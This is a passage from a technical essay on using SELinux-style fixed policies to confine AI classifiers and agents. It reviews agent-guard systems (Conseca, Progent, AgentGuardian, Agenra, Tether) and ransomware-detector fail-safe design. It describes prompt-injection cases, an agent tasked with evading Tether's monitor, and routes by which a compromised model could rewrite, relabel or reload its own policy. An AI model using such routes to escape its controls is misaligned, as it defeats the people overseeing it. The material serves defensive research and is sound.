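Some domain has to keep those permissions, though, or nobody could ever correct the policy. Smalley and Craig let Android load new policy files while running, but only from a directory reserved for the system's own account to write to. The guarantee therefore assumes that the programs and people with that access don't misuse it. Anderson also warned that anyone who builds or maintains the operating system could leave a hidden way in. The report proposed having people with full security clearance write the security code in a secure environment, since software can't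 be used to establish that its own developers are trustworthy.

### The labels are right

Wrong labels can come from ordinary software as well as from a classifier. Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025) reported three flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, which are isolated environments that share the host machine's kernel. Each flaw could let a malicious container take control of the host.

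SELinux's default policy should stop attacks that use the flaw CVE-2025-52565, because the files at risk keep labels that the container may not write to. It doesn't help against CVE-2025-31133, because in that case runc gives the file the container's own label. CVE-2025-52881 can leave the container without its proper label, and an attacker who combines it with CVE-2025-52565 gets around the policy.

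Labels can also confine a process when other protections fail. Smalley and Craig tested several exploits, including Zimperlich, which caused Android to start a malicious app as root. Android set the SELinux label in a separate step that still worked, so the app ran as root in an unprivileged domain and couldn't use root's special powers.

Some storage, such as the vfat filesystems common on USB sticks, can't hold a label for each file, so SELinux can only label the whole filesystem. If Joe's administrator permitted `import` after all, the photo organizer could read everything on the stick, not only the photos. Smalley and Craig reduced the risk of wrong labels on Android's own files by having the build tools label them when creating the system image, which avoided a separate labeling pass on the device.

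### The rules express what the administrator meant

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in the domain `agent_t` and doesn't want the agent to put code on its live servers. Files in the deployment area have the type `deploy_t`, and no rule lets `agent_t` write to that type. The policy does contain these rules, among others:

```
allow agent_t  source_t : file { read write };
allow build_t  source_t : file { read };
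allow build_t  deploy_t : file { write };
```

`build_t` is the domain of a build service, which turns source files into a finished program and deploys it to the live servers. The agent writes a source file, which the build service then reads and builds into the program. SELinux correctly permits each step, so the agent's code runs on the live servers even though the agent never wrote to the deployment area.

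To find such routes, draw an arrow from each domain to every type that it can write, and from each type to every domain that can read it. Let $\mathrm{Reach}(d)$ be everything that can be reached from domain $d$ by following the arrows. In this example,

$$\texttt{agent\_t} \to \texttt{source\_t} \to \texttt{build\_t} \to \texttt{deploy\_t}$$

so `deploy_t` is in $\mathrm{Reach}(\texttt{agent\_t})$. The administrator wanted to keep it out of that set, but the policy only rules out a direct arrow. A full check would also need arrows for messages between processes and for program files that one domain can change and another runs.

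If the graph has no path from the agent to the deployment area and the other conditions hold, nothing the agent writes can affect that area through the channels in the graph. A path doesn't prove that an attack is possible, because the build service might use only a version number from the agent's file. The check has to be this strict because, according to Schneider's analysis, a monitor can't forbid exactly the runs in which information flowed from one place to another. Whether it flowed depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy that rules out the flow, such as forbidding every path.

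Here, that would prevent the company from deploying anything the agent wrote. A more practical change is to add a review step in its own domain, `review_t`, which reads source files and writes the ones it accepts as `approved_t`. The build service loses its access to `source_t` and reads only `approved_t`. The agent's code can still reach the servers, but only through `review_t`. As with the labeler in Boebert and Kain's design, one can tell from the rules that nothing bypasses the review, but not whether the review is any good. If the reviewer is a learned classifier, in the worst case it accepts everything, and the agent can again put anything on the servers.

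Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about a similar gap at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to that file, then let it overwrite the billing records.

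The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The engineers added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy recommended capabilities instead (not the Linux privileges of the same name). A capability both identifies a file and authorizes access to it, so a user who had no capability for the billing file would have had nothing to pass to the compiler.

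SELinux could have protected the billing file by giving it a type that the compiler's domain can't write to. But the compiler has to write to the statistics file, so a user could still have named that file as the place for debugging output and wiped out the statistics.

### Checking every setting the classifier can select

If a classifier can flip booleans, checking the policy in its default state is not enough. Suppose one boolean lets `build_t` read the agent's source files, and another lets it write to the deployment area. There is a path from the agent to the servers only when both are on.

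The administrator could rule out that combination and let the classifier choose only between the two settings in which only one boolean is on. Checking each setting separately would then find no path. But the classifier can select one setting and then the other. The build service can read the agent's file and keep a copy under the first setting, then deploy the copy under the second, so the agent's code reaches the servers even though neither setting contains the whole path.

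The check therefore has to use one graph containing every arrow that exists under any setting the classifier can select. This matches the bound for switching. It is also less work than checking each setting separately, since 20 booleans have over a million settings but only one combined graph. The combined graph may show paths that can't occur in practice, for example because the build service erases everything it has read before the setting changes. The administrator would need separate evidence that a path can't occur before dismissing it. Booleans the classifier can't control can stay at their current values in the check, provided nobody changes them later.

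### What SELinux has stopped and what it has missed

Smalley and Craig tested their Android policy against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access, and against three flaws in individual apps. They had written the policy before reading about any of the exploits or flaws, so they couldn't have tailored it to them. SELinux blocked four of the root exploits (GingerBreak, Exploid, KillingInTheNameOf and Mempodroid). The other three (Zimperlich, RageAgainstTheCage and psneuter) still worked, but the attacker's process stayed in an unprivileged domain. Skype, Lookout and Opera Mobile had each left private files open to every other app, and the policy would have kept the other apps out.

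Smalley and Craig also considered a better-prepared attacker using GingerBreak. Each time the policy blocked a step, they allowed that step and let the exploit continue. The policy blocked it again at several later stages, and the root shell it finally obtained had no more access than before. SELinux confined Mempodroid at first, but blocked it completely only after Smalley and Craig had written rules for the program it attacked and modified that program.

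These results come from the system's own designers, and the exploits were written for phones without SELinux. Anderson had already warned that "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it, can reveal flaws but can't show that a system is secure. We can learn little from these ten cases about how often SELinux would stop an attacker who had studied the policy. But they do show that a policy based on what programs normally need can block attacks that its writers had never seen. Smalley (2014) reported that on ordinary phones, SELinux in Android 4.4 also prevented exploitation of a flaw that had been in the system since 2010 and that Android fixed only in version 4.4.3.

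Evidence on containers is more mixed. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis in which 56.82% of 88 common exploits could break through containers with default settings. In the same analysis, kernel security features, including mandatory access control, did more to prevent attackers from gaining privileges than the containers' own isolation.

A kernel flaw known as Copy Fail allows a more direct comparison, because systems with several different policies faced it in 2026. The flaw was in the kernel's cryptographic interface and let a user with an account on the machine become root. *Copy Fail on Debian and SE Linux* (2026) reports tests in which unconfined users, the default on Debian, could exploit the flaw, but SELinux blocked the published exploit for confined users, even on a vulnerable kernel. *GrapheneOS is protected against Copy Fail and similar vulnerabilities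 by SELinux* reports that ordinary Android apps can't open the type of socket that leads to the flawed code, and that `neverallow` rules prevent phone makers from adding a rule that would let them. Docker responded by supplying an extra SELinux module that denies containers this type of socket, which suggests that the usual container policy had allowed it.

| Where the attacker's program runs | What SELinux did about Copy Fail |
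|---|---|
| Debian, unconfined user | did not stop it |
| Debian, confined user | blocked the published exploit |
| Android, ordinary app | denied access to the flawed code |
| Docker container | needed an extra module to deny access |

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) lists SELinux in enforcing mode among the measures that reduce the risk, alongside kernel fixes. SELinux is useful even when a fix is planned, because the fix can arrive after an exploit. In this case, a working exploit was public on April 29, and Red Hat released its first fixed product on May 4. During those five days, administrators had to find and apply a workaround unless their policy already kept untrusted programs away from the flawed code.

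Two more sets of kernel flaws followed within weeks. In a quick test, *Dirty Frag on Debian and SE Linux* (2026) found that a confined user was not vulnerable to the first set. *Dirty Clone and SE Linux* (2026) found that SELinux denied a confined user a network privilege that the published attack on another flaw required. Tests like these show only that one exploit failed on one system. Another exploit for the same flaw might not need the step that SELinux denied. Android's rule against Copy Fail is broader, because it stops every exploit that has to open that type of socket.

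## Keeping the policy separate from the model

A policy can limit a classifier's mistakes only if the classifier can't change the policy. This separation of policy from inference is independent of SELinux's separation of policy from enforcement, which keeps the rules out of the code that blocks requests.

### Policy and enforcement in Flask

SELinux takes its structure from Flask, an architecture that Spencer and colleagues published in 1999. They wanted one operating system to support many security policies, so they kept the policy out of the code that enforces it. In Flask, object managers control files, processes, network connections and other resources, and a security server holds the policy. When a program tries to write to a file, the object manager for files sends the security server the labels of the program and the file. The security server returns the operations that the policy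 permits, and the object manager allows the write only if it is one of them.

Object managers handle each label as a number, which only the security server can translate back into a label such as `shadow_t`. An administrator can therefore replace the whole policy, even with one that uses different kinds of label, without changing the enforcement code.

Flask doesn't restrict how the security server makes its decisions. An engineer could replace its rules with a language model, and the object managers would enforce the model's decisions just as strictly. That system would still separate policy from enforcement, but nothing would limit the access a wrong decision could allow. Spencer and colleagues also made policies easy to replace, which is dangerous if a model can replace them.

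### Why the model must not control the policy

The guarantee in the previous section holds for every classifier because the bound $B$ is the same for all of them. If a classifier $c$ can influence the policy, the bound becomes $B(c)$, and the worst case is

$$\bigcup_c B(c)$$

which contains every request that some classifier could get the policy to permit.

In SELinux, $B$ depends on the rules, the labels and which policy the kernel has loaded, so an attacker who controls any of these can change $B$. Suppose an attacker controls the model and wants Joe's photo organizer to write to `/etc/shadow`. The attacker could have the model add a rule that lets `photo_t` write to `shadow_t`, relabel the password file as a photo, or reload an old policy from before the administrator confined the photo organizer. So besides denying the model's domain permission to load rules, flip booleans and turn off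 enforcement, the administrator has to deny it the relabeling permissions `relabelfrom` and `relabelto` and write access to the policy files.

Even then, the model might change the policy through another program. Suppose a company keeps its SELinux rules in the same repository as its code, and a service compiles and loads them every night. A coding agent that can edit the repository can rewrite the policy without having the `load_policy` permission itself. The policy files must therefore lie outside $\mathrm{Reach}(d)$ in the previous section's graph, where $d$ is the model's domain.

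To block anything, the model needs a channel to the enforcement layer, and the bound depends on what can pass through that channel. If the channel accepts only a fixed set of values $V$, and each value puts one prepared policy into force, the bound is the union of those policies, as it is for switching. An administrator can check this union before the model runs. With two values, `normal` and `restrict`, there are only two policies to combine. If the channel accepts the text of new rules, the union covers every policy that anyone could write, and checking it in advance achieves nothing. The program that receives the model's output needs permission to change the policy, so it is part of the security mechanism. It should be short and reject any value outside $V$.

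*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) makes a similar separation for language-model agents. The agent may request tool calls, but it may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. It can't supply the text of an email directly. Instead, it names a stored result, and the monitor looks up the contents and where they came from. This boundary relies on the identity of Python objects inside one process, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own code in that process might get around it.

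### Getting rules that fit the task

The main objection to a fixed policy is that its writer can't foresee what each task needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting an email, which may be right when the user is clearing out trash and wrong at other times. They argue that fixed rules will permit too much in some contexts and too little in others, and that people who have to confirm every action get tired and approve too much. Writing rules by hand is also slow. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, say that practical SELinux policies took about five years of effort.

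SELinux administrators already have a tool for deriving rules from experience, `audit2allow`. They run a program in permissive mode, and `audit2allow` turns the logged violations into `allow` rules. The tool can't tell which requests the program should have made. In GitHub's example from the first section, SELinux stopped the system logger from appending to a log file that had the wrong type. From that entry, `audit2allow` would produce

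`allow syslogd_t named_conf_t : file append;`

This lets the logger add text to the name server's configuration files, even though the right fix is to correct one label. The new rules can also permit actions that aren't in the log. If Joe's photo organizer fetches a map during the trial, a rule for that connection may permit `upload` as well.

AgentGuardian, a system by Abaev and colleagues, learns rules for an agent's tools. It records the agent's runs during a trial period, groups similar inputs to each tool, and derives a text pattern and numerical limits for each group. A language model then merges the patterns. The system also records the order of the agent's tool calls and later rejects any order it hasn't recorded.

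Abaev and colleagues tested it on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 recorded runs for each. The learned rules caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless runs. Half of those rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. With only 10 recorded runs, the pattern for the file-writing tool accepted practically any text.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. A separate program then checks every action against that policy. The model is given the user's request and other information that the developer trusts, but not the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions. In tests on 20 office tasks, an agent completed 14.0 on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Conseca also blocked the agent from forwarding emails on the instructions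 of a planted message, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with two fixed policies. One allowed everything except deletion; its agent completed 12.2 tasks, but the policy didn't stop the forwarding. The other banned every change to files or email, and its agent completed none, because every task required a change. Both policies were very crude, so the comparison doesn't show how Conseca would do against rules that an expert had written for an office assistant.

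Progent, the system of Shi and colleagues described earlier, goes further and revises the rules while the agent works.

| System | Where the rules come from | When they can change |
|---|---|---|
| `audit2allow` | logged denials | when an administrator adds new rules |
| AgentGuardian | recorded runs | at periodic updates |
| Conseca | the user's request and other trusted information | at the start of each task |
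| Progent | the user's request, then the results of tool calls | during the task |

### When the rules and the verdicts share a source

Once in force, a rule applies to every later request, however persuasive. If a model has written rules that permit the set $W$ and can't change them, only requests in $W$ can be allowed from then on. But $W$ may include the requests that the classifier gets wrong.

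Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on the same recorded runs from which a tool derived the policy, and that ransomware was already active on the machine during the recording. The policy permits the encryption because it appears in the record, and the classifier treats it as normal for the same reason. In the extreme case, the policy and the classifier permit exactly the same requests, so $W = C$ and

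$$W \cap C = C$$

The policy then blocks nothing the classifier would have let through. In the formula for combined misses, the classifier's miss rate on cases the policy misses is 1.

Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during the trial period, though they suggest dropping rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Their results also show that an agent's own mistakes can get into its rules. When they replaced the agent's model with a smaller one, its planning errors entered the recorded runs and produced worse policies. The number of harmless runs that failed through the agent's own errors rose from 6 to 37.

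Using the same model to run the agent and write its rules creates a similar overlap. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o for both in their main tests. On the ASB benchmark, attacks still succeeded 3.9% of the time, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate ones. A tool that looks relevant to the agent is likely to look relevant to the same model when it writes the rules. With hand-written rules, the rate fell to 0%.

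Writing the policy early can reduce this overlap. Progent's model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have altered. On the AgentDojo benchmark, that policy by itself cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Later updates are riskier because the model has to read the latest tool result to write them, although it decides whether an update is needed without seeing that result.

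Conseca's model never reads such results, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the drawback. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the model can't write suitable rules without reading the email. An attacker can often write the very information that would make a rule precise. Even the trusted information may not be safe, since an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

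A model can also write a bad rule with no attacker involved. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the rule for replying to work emails checks whether the recipient's address contains `@work.com`, so `eve@work.com.example`, an address outside the company, would pass. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca undermines its guarantee by assuming the policy generator is safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian promise only that no action will fall outside the generated policy, and an email to that outside address would comply with it.

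### Prohibitions that generated rules can't override

One repair is to let a tool or model write rules, but only within limits that it can't change. In SELinux, an administrator can set such limits with `neverallow`:

`neverallow { domain -passwd_t } shadow_t : file write;`

Here `domain` stands for every process domain, and `-passwd_t` exempts the password tool. If `audit2allow` or a model produces a rule that lets `photo_t` write to the password file, the policy won't compile. The prohibition also covers domains added later.

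The compiler makes this check and the kernel doesn't, so a model that can load a policy it compiled elsewhere can bypass the check. A list of prohibitions also loses part of the advantage of denying by default. If the model writes the `allow` rules, SELinux blocks a harmful action that nobody foresaw only if the model hasn't allowed it. An outer policy that lists every permission the model may grant, like the set $O$ in the section on combining classifiers with policies, blocks everything else by default.

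How the two sets of rules combine also matters. In Progent's published algorithm, the model's rules decide any call that the fixed policy doesn't mention. Tether's policy language has a `require` statement that avoids this. A policy that requires another permits an action only if both permit it:

$$P = P_{\mathrm{local}} \cap P_{\mathrm{required}}$$

If the required policy denies whatever it doesn't mention, the local rules can't fill the gap.

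### Updates that only remove permissions

Another repair is to let the model narrow its own policy freely but never widen it. Between approvals, the permitted sets in Progent then form a shrinking sequence:

$$W_0 \supseteq W_1 \supseteq W_2 \supseteq \dots$$

An attacker who completely controls the updates can block useful calls but can't add new ones.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows why this isn't enough for many tasks. A user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The useful expansion of the policy and the harmful one both come from text the agent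 has read. A rule against all expansions would block both, and the agent couldn't finish the task. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack in the AgentDojo tests succeeded.

Comparing permitted sets also fails when permissions can be used up. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its first permission covers one deletion of B, and its second covers one deletion of A. The monitor counts each call against the first unused permission that covers it. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A first uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. The change blocks a useful sequence and also lets the agent delete A twice.

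The same example in reverse shows that an update that only removes permissions can make a new sequence possible. The wider version blocks the sequence "delete A, then delete B", but narrowing the first permission back to B alone allows it. Checking only the first request would miss this, because the agent could request either deletion at the start both before and after the change. For permissions with quotas, a safe update therefore requires checking whole sequences.

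### What Agenra proves

Agenra is a policy language for agents. Its enforcement core is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Its main example is an agent that has to remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. The address isn't known when the task begins, so the policy leaves a blank and specifies which directory lookup may fill it. This lets the policy use information from the task without letting the agent write a rule.

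Shivakumar and colleagues prove that each admitted call is permitted by both the user's list and the application's, and that no permission exceeds its quota. If a rule requires an email's text to come from a particular tool, the monitor admits only text that did. They also prove that when Agenra certifies a change to the permissions, every sequence of calls that worked before still works, however long it is.

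These proofs assume that the system handles one call at a time. Those about policy changes also assume that outside services return the same results under the old and new versions. All of them rely on the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, and on correct descriptions of what each tool does. If the tool that removes private fields misses one, Agenra will still treat the output as public.

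In a test on 51 policy changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two preserves every old sequence, but it also lets the agent send the report twice if a reviewer approves both calls.

The proofs can't supply a missing rule either. In trials with the Qwen model, planted instructions led an unguarded agent to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, as did a simple guard handwritten by Shivakumar and colleagues. But when they later replayed the agents' calls, Agenra's original policy allowed five emails whose text came from the wrong tool, while the handwritten guard allowed none. They had to add a rule about the source of the text.

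Enforcement takes little time. Sequences of three to five calls took 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core, about 1.7 to 2 times as long as with a Python version. Setting up a task took 22 milliseconds, and checking a policy change took roughly a tenth of a second. If Agenra can't certify a change, it can search for harmful sequences up to a chosen length, which is much slower. A search of the report example took 0.8 seconds for six steps and 154 seconds for eight.

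### What Tether proves

Tether handles agents that run arbitrary commands, whose effects are hard to predict from the command text. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and traces the command's calls to the kernel. It uses these calls to infer actions such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

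Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for each file and copies the label whenever a command copies the file's contents. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and denies the second. Ordinary SELinux rules would treat both the same way, because writing to a file doesn't change its type.

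Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that no local rule can override a required policy and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. For the policy in their experiments, they also proved seven properties that hold for sequences of any length. For example, an agent that starts without secret data never receives any, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges. A language model helped write the policy and the proofs, but that doesn't weaken the seven properties, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

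All of this depends on Tether inferring the right actions. Sistla and colleagues didn't prove that it does, and they also assume that the kernel, the tracing layer and the network proxy work correctly. They tested the inference with randomly generated commands and with an agent told to get past the monitor. The first version let 40% of that agent's attacks succeed, partly because it missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded.

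On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The 344 exclude attacks that used databases or background processes, and attacks such as putting malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. The perfect score may not carry over to new attacks, because the policy permits any action that no rule covers and Sistla and colleagues refined it on runs from the same benchmarks. The seven proved properties would still hold for new attacks if Tether inferred the actions correctly.

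Sistla and colleagues also tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same runs, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. With its default instructions, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave the judge the full text of Tether's policy, its wrongful blocks fell to 3.5%, fewer than Tether's, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks, partly because it sometimes failed to apply the policy and allowed connections to addresses that weren't listed.

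Tether's tracing slowed the experiments, but Sistla and colleagues don't say by how much. Of the 74 wrongful blocks, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files and seven involved undeclared internet addresses. The other 17 came from reading sensitive files, often through commands that search every file on the machine. Tether can't determine whether the agent used what such a command read, so it treats the data as used and blocks later actions.

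## Fail-closed defaults and what they do not catch

Sometimes a policy or classifier returns no decision because no rule matches the request, a file has lost its label, or the classifier has crashed. A fail-closed system then denies access, while a fail-open system permits it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to permit it. They called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the paper's design principles in the lecture slides *CSE 127*. The argument depends on which mistakes people notice. Suppose Joe's administrator lists what the photo organizer may do and forgets `import`. Joe can't open photos from a USB stick, so he complains and gets a new rule. If the administrator instead lists what the program may not do and forgets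 `key`, the program can read Joe's private login key, and nobody notices because everything works. Somebody will overlook something in a large system, so Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the default that makes the mistake noticeable.

The argument for fail-closed defaults works when a permission is mistakenly left off the list. But the list can also contain a permission that shouldn't be there, and nobody notices that in ordinary use. A classifier's false permit is this kind of mistake.

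### What SELinux does when something is missing

SELinux denies access when no rule allows it, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. In the kernel code that Smalley revised in the patch *selinux*, each decision starts with no permissions, and SELinux adds only those that the rules allow.

The kernel gives a file with no label the type `unlabeled_t`, which Fedora's troubleshooting text calls a sign of "a serious labeling problem". Grift (2020), in *objects.md*, describes the same fallback for files and processes whose labels become invalid under a new policy. If the administrator removed `photo_t` from the policy while the photo organizer was running, the kernel would treat the process as unlabeled.

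SELinux treats `unlabeled_t` as an ordinary type, so it denies access to these files unless a rule allows it. But a single rule that lets `photo_t` read `unlabeled_t` would let it read every file that loses its label, whatever the file contains. The `audit2allow` tool would suggest that rule if the organizer had tried to read one unlabeled photo during its trial period.

Kernel upgrades cause another problem, because a new kernel may check classes or permissions that an older policy doesn't define. Paris (2007), in the kernel patch *SELinux*, let policy writers choose whether the kernel denies the unknown access, allows it, or refuses to load the policy. The kernel denies it by default, but Linux distributions make their own choice. Packt's *Distinguishing between policies* reports that Red Hat's system allows unknown permissions and Gentoo's denies them. The sample output in Red Hat's *Changing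 SELinux states and modes* also shows the setting as "allowed".

Allowing permissions that the policy does not define keeps programs working after an upgrade, but the new check then has no effect until somebody updates the policy. An administrator who has read every rule may therefore still not know everything in the permitted set $P$.

If no policy has loaded, SELinux fails open. Android's copy of the kernel code grants every permission until the first policy loads, and a code comment from CentOS describes SELinux in this state as "effectively permissive". The kernel can't deny everything at this stage, because the machine has to run programs and read files to load a policy.

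The kernel first starts init, which closes the gap by loading the policy and starts everything else. In the SELinux library code that Nest publishes, init halts the machine if the first load fails in enforcing mode, and otherwise continues. Red Hat's *System cannot boot* shows the resulting message that the policy failed to load, followed by a frozen startup.

This safeguard works only if the kernel's startup options or the configuration file sets enforcing mode. If neither sets a mode, the library defaults to permissive. A machine that had lost both its configuration file and its policy could then start normally, with SELinux permitting everything.

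The library can also load the wrong policy without reporting an error. Policy file names end in a format number, such as 31. If the file with the highest number is missing, the library looks for lower numbers and loads the first one it finds. That file might date from before the administrator confined the photo organizer.

### How permissive mode reverses the result

Permissive mode turns each of these denials into a permit:

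| What goes wrong | Enforcing mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | denies | permits and logs |
| A file has no label | follows the rules for `unlabeled_t` | permits |
| A new file or process would get an invalid label | refuses to create it | creates it anyway |
| The policy doesn't define the class | denies, unless the policy allows unknown classes | permits |
| The first policy load fails | init halts the machine | the machine starts without a policy |

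If the policy denied unknown classes, the kernel used to treat a request involving one as an error and refuse it even in permissive mode. Smalley's patch made this an ordinary denial, so permissive mode now allows the request.

The log can make permissive mode hard to distinguish from enforcing mode. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* describes a web server that read a file the policy didn't let it read. The SELinux entry contains the word "denied", but the accompanying system call record contains `success=yes`. Permissive mode also logs only the first of a series of identical denials, so a single line may represent thousands of successful writes.

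An administrator can make one domain permissive and leave the rest of the machine in enforcing mode, as Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* explains. This is safer than making the whole machine permissive, but the exception is easy to forget. The usual status command, `getenforce`, reports only the machine-wide mode, so it would still print "Enforcing" if `photo_t` were permissive.

### A block flag or an expiring permit

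SELinux has no default for a missing classifier verdict, because its rules don't refer to a classifier. Whoever connects the two has to choose the default. Two simple ways of connecting them have opposite defaults.

With a block flag, access is open until the classifier sets the flag. The ransomware prototype of Begovic and colleagues works this way. With an expiring permit, access is closed until the classifier approves, and it closes again unless the classifier keeps renewing its approval. For a request $r$ at time $t$, the two conditions are

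$$\text{block flag:} \quad r \in P \;\text{ and }\; b(t) = 0$$

$$\text{expiring permit:} \quad r \in P \;\text{ and }\; t < t_a + L$$

Here $b(t)$ is 1 while the flag is on, $t_a$ is the time of the latest approval, and $L$ is how long an approval lasts. Both designs can only veto requests, so neither lets through a request outside $P$. They differ in what happens to requests within $P$ when the verdicts stop.

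Suppose the classifier controls whether `photo_t` may write to Joe's photos. Each approval lasts 200 milliseconds, and the classifier normally renews it every 100. The classifier crashes at noon and restarts 30 seconds later. During the outage, the photo organizer turns out to be ransomware and encrypts 50 photos per second, which the policy permits.

| State at the moment of the crash | Time open | Time closed | Photos lost |
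|---|---|---|---|
| Block flag off | 30 s | 0 s | 1,500 |
| Block flag on | 0 s | 30 s | 0 |
| Permit just renewed | 0.2 s | 29.8 s | 10 |
| No valid permit | 0 s | 30 s | 0 |

The expiring permit cuts the worst loss from 1,500 photos to 10. But if the organizer is harmless, the permit stops Joe from saving anything for 29.8 seconds, whereas the block flag causes no interruption if it was off.

A flag that was on when the classifier crashed stays on until something clears it. Reloading the policy doesn't clear it, because a reload preserves the values of SELinux booleans, according to the manual page *load_policy(8)*.

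An attacker may also be able to choose when the outage happens. If a malformed input crashes the classifier, the attacker gets 30 seconds of access under a block flag. With an expiring permit, the attacker gets at most the last 200 milliseconds before it expires, though they can still inconvenience Joe.

### Making the permit expire

SELinux booleans don't expire, so an expiring permit needs a separate program, a watchdog, to switch the boolean off when the permit expires. If the watchdog crashes while access is open, access stays open, as it does with a block flag. One remedy is for init to restart the watchdog whenever it stops, and for the watchdog to withdraw all permits as soon as it starts. The system then relies on init and a short program that engineers can verify, rather than on a large model staying up. Revocation is still limited, as described in the section on guarantees, because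 a program that has already mapped a photo into memory may be able to keep writing to it after the permit lapses.

The lifetime should start when the system collects the evidence. Suppose the classifier examines the organizer at noon, but its approval sits in a queue for 20 seconds. If the watchdog counts 200 milliseconds from the message's arrival, it opens access based on evidence that is 20 seconds old, but if it counts from noon, the approval has expired before it arrives. A late verdict does more harm with a block flag, because Joe loses 1,000 photos if the order to block arrives 20 seconds late.

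Whether access is controlled by a block flag or an expiring permit, the program that receives the classifier's verdicts should discard any value outside a fixed set. With a block flag, discarding a garbled order to block leaves access open, but with an expiring permit, discarding a garbled approval lets the permit expire, which closes access.

With a lifetime of 200 milliseconds and a renewal due every 100, any delay of more than 100 milliseconds interrupts Joe's work. A lifetime of two seconds would tolerate almost any ordinary delay, but ransomware could then encrypt up to 100 photos after a crash.

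### Confident false permits

No default helps if the classifier runs normally but gives the wrong answer, because defaults apply only when an answer is missing, late or unreadable. Suppose the classifier labels `scramble` as ordinary photo editing with 99% confidence and renews its approval every 100 milliseconds in the right format. The permit never lapses, and after 30 seconds the organizer has encrypted 1,500 photos, as many as it would have with a block flag and no classifier.

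Engineers can set the system to deny whenever the classifier is unsure, which catches some errors. Begovic and colleagues tested their ransomware detector at several thresholds. At 0.5, it detected 97% of encryption. Lowering the threshold to 0.3, so that the detector blocked on weaker evidence, raised detection to 99% but reduced the share of blocks that were correct from 97% to 95%. The remaining 1% of encryption scored below 0.3, so the detector was fairly confident that it was harmless.

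Even a classifier with accurate confidence estimates makes confident mistakes. If it is right in 99% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence, 10,000 such approvals will include about 100 false permits. An attacker who can shape the requests may achieve a much higher rate of false permits by searching for requests that the classifier confidently misjudges.

SELinux has the same limitation. It has a fallback for a file with no label, but not for a private key mislabeled as a photo. It denies a request that no rule covers, but permits one that an overly broad rule covers by mistake. The outdated policy file in the earlier example loads successfully, so init does not halt.

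### Lost availability

Failing closed can make a machine unusable over a small fault. The openSUSE forum thread *Selinux causes system to fail during boot* describes a user's computer that stopped starting after a routine update. The only thing wrong was one SELinux configuration file.

Sometimes the default also blocks the repair. SELinux doesn't label files that programs create while it is disabled, so an administrator who turns it back on has to relabel them. Red Hat warns that if init needs one of the unlabeled files, the machine may fail to start before the relabeling service can run. It therefore tells administrators to start the machine in permissive mode and return to enforcing mode after the relabeling.

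### Provoked denials

If a classifier blocks programs that behave suspiciously, an attacker can try to make a useful program look suspicious. Begovic and colleagues consider an attacker who makes a critical service, such as a database, read and write files the way ransomware does, so that the system blocks the service. Their answer is to run critical services, including the backup service, outside the domain that the classifier controls, so that the classifier can't block them however strange their behavior looks.

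As with exempting `view` from the classifier, the drawback is that the classifier can't stop the backup service if an attacker takes it over.

Begovic and colleagues add that a provoked denial affects only the context of the process that triggered it. However, an SELinux boolean changes the rules for a whole domain, so if Joe's photo organizer and a downloaded game share a domain, the game can imitate ransomware and stop the organizer from saving photos. Giving each program its own domain and boolean would prevent this, but somebody would have to write and maintain a policy for each program.

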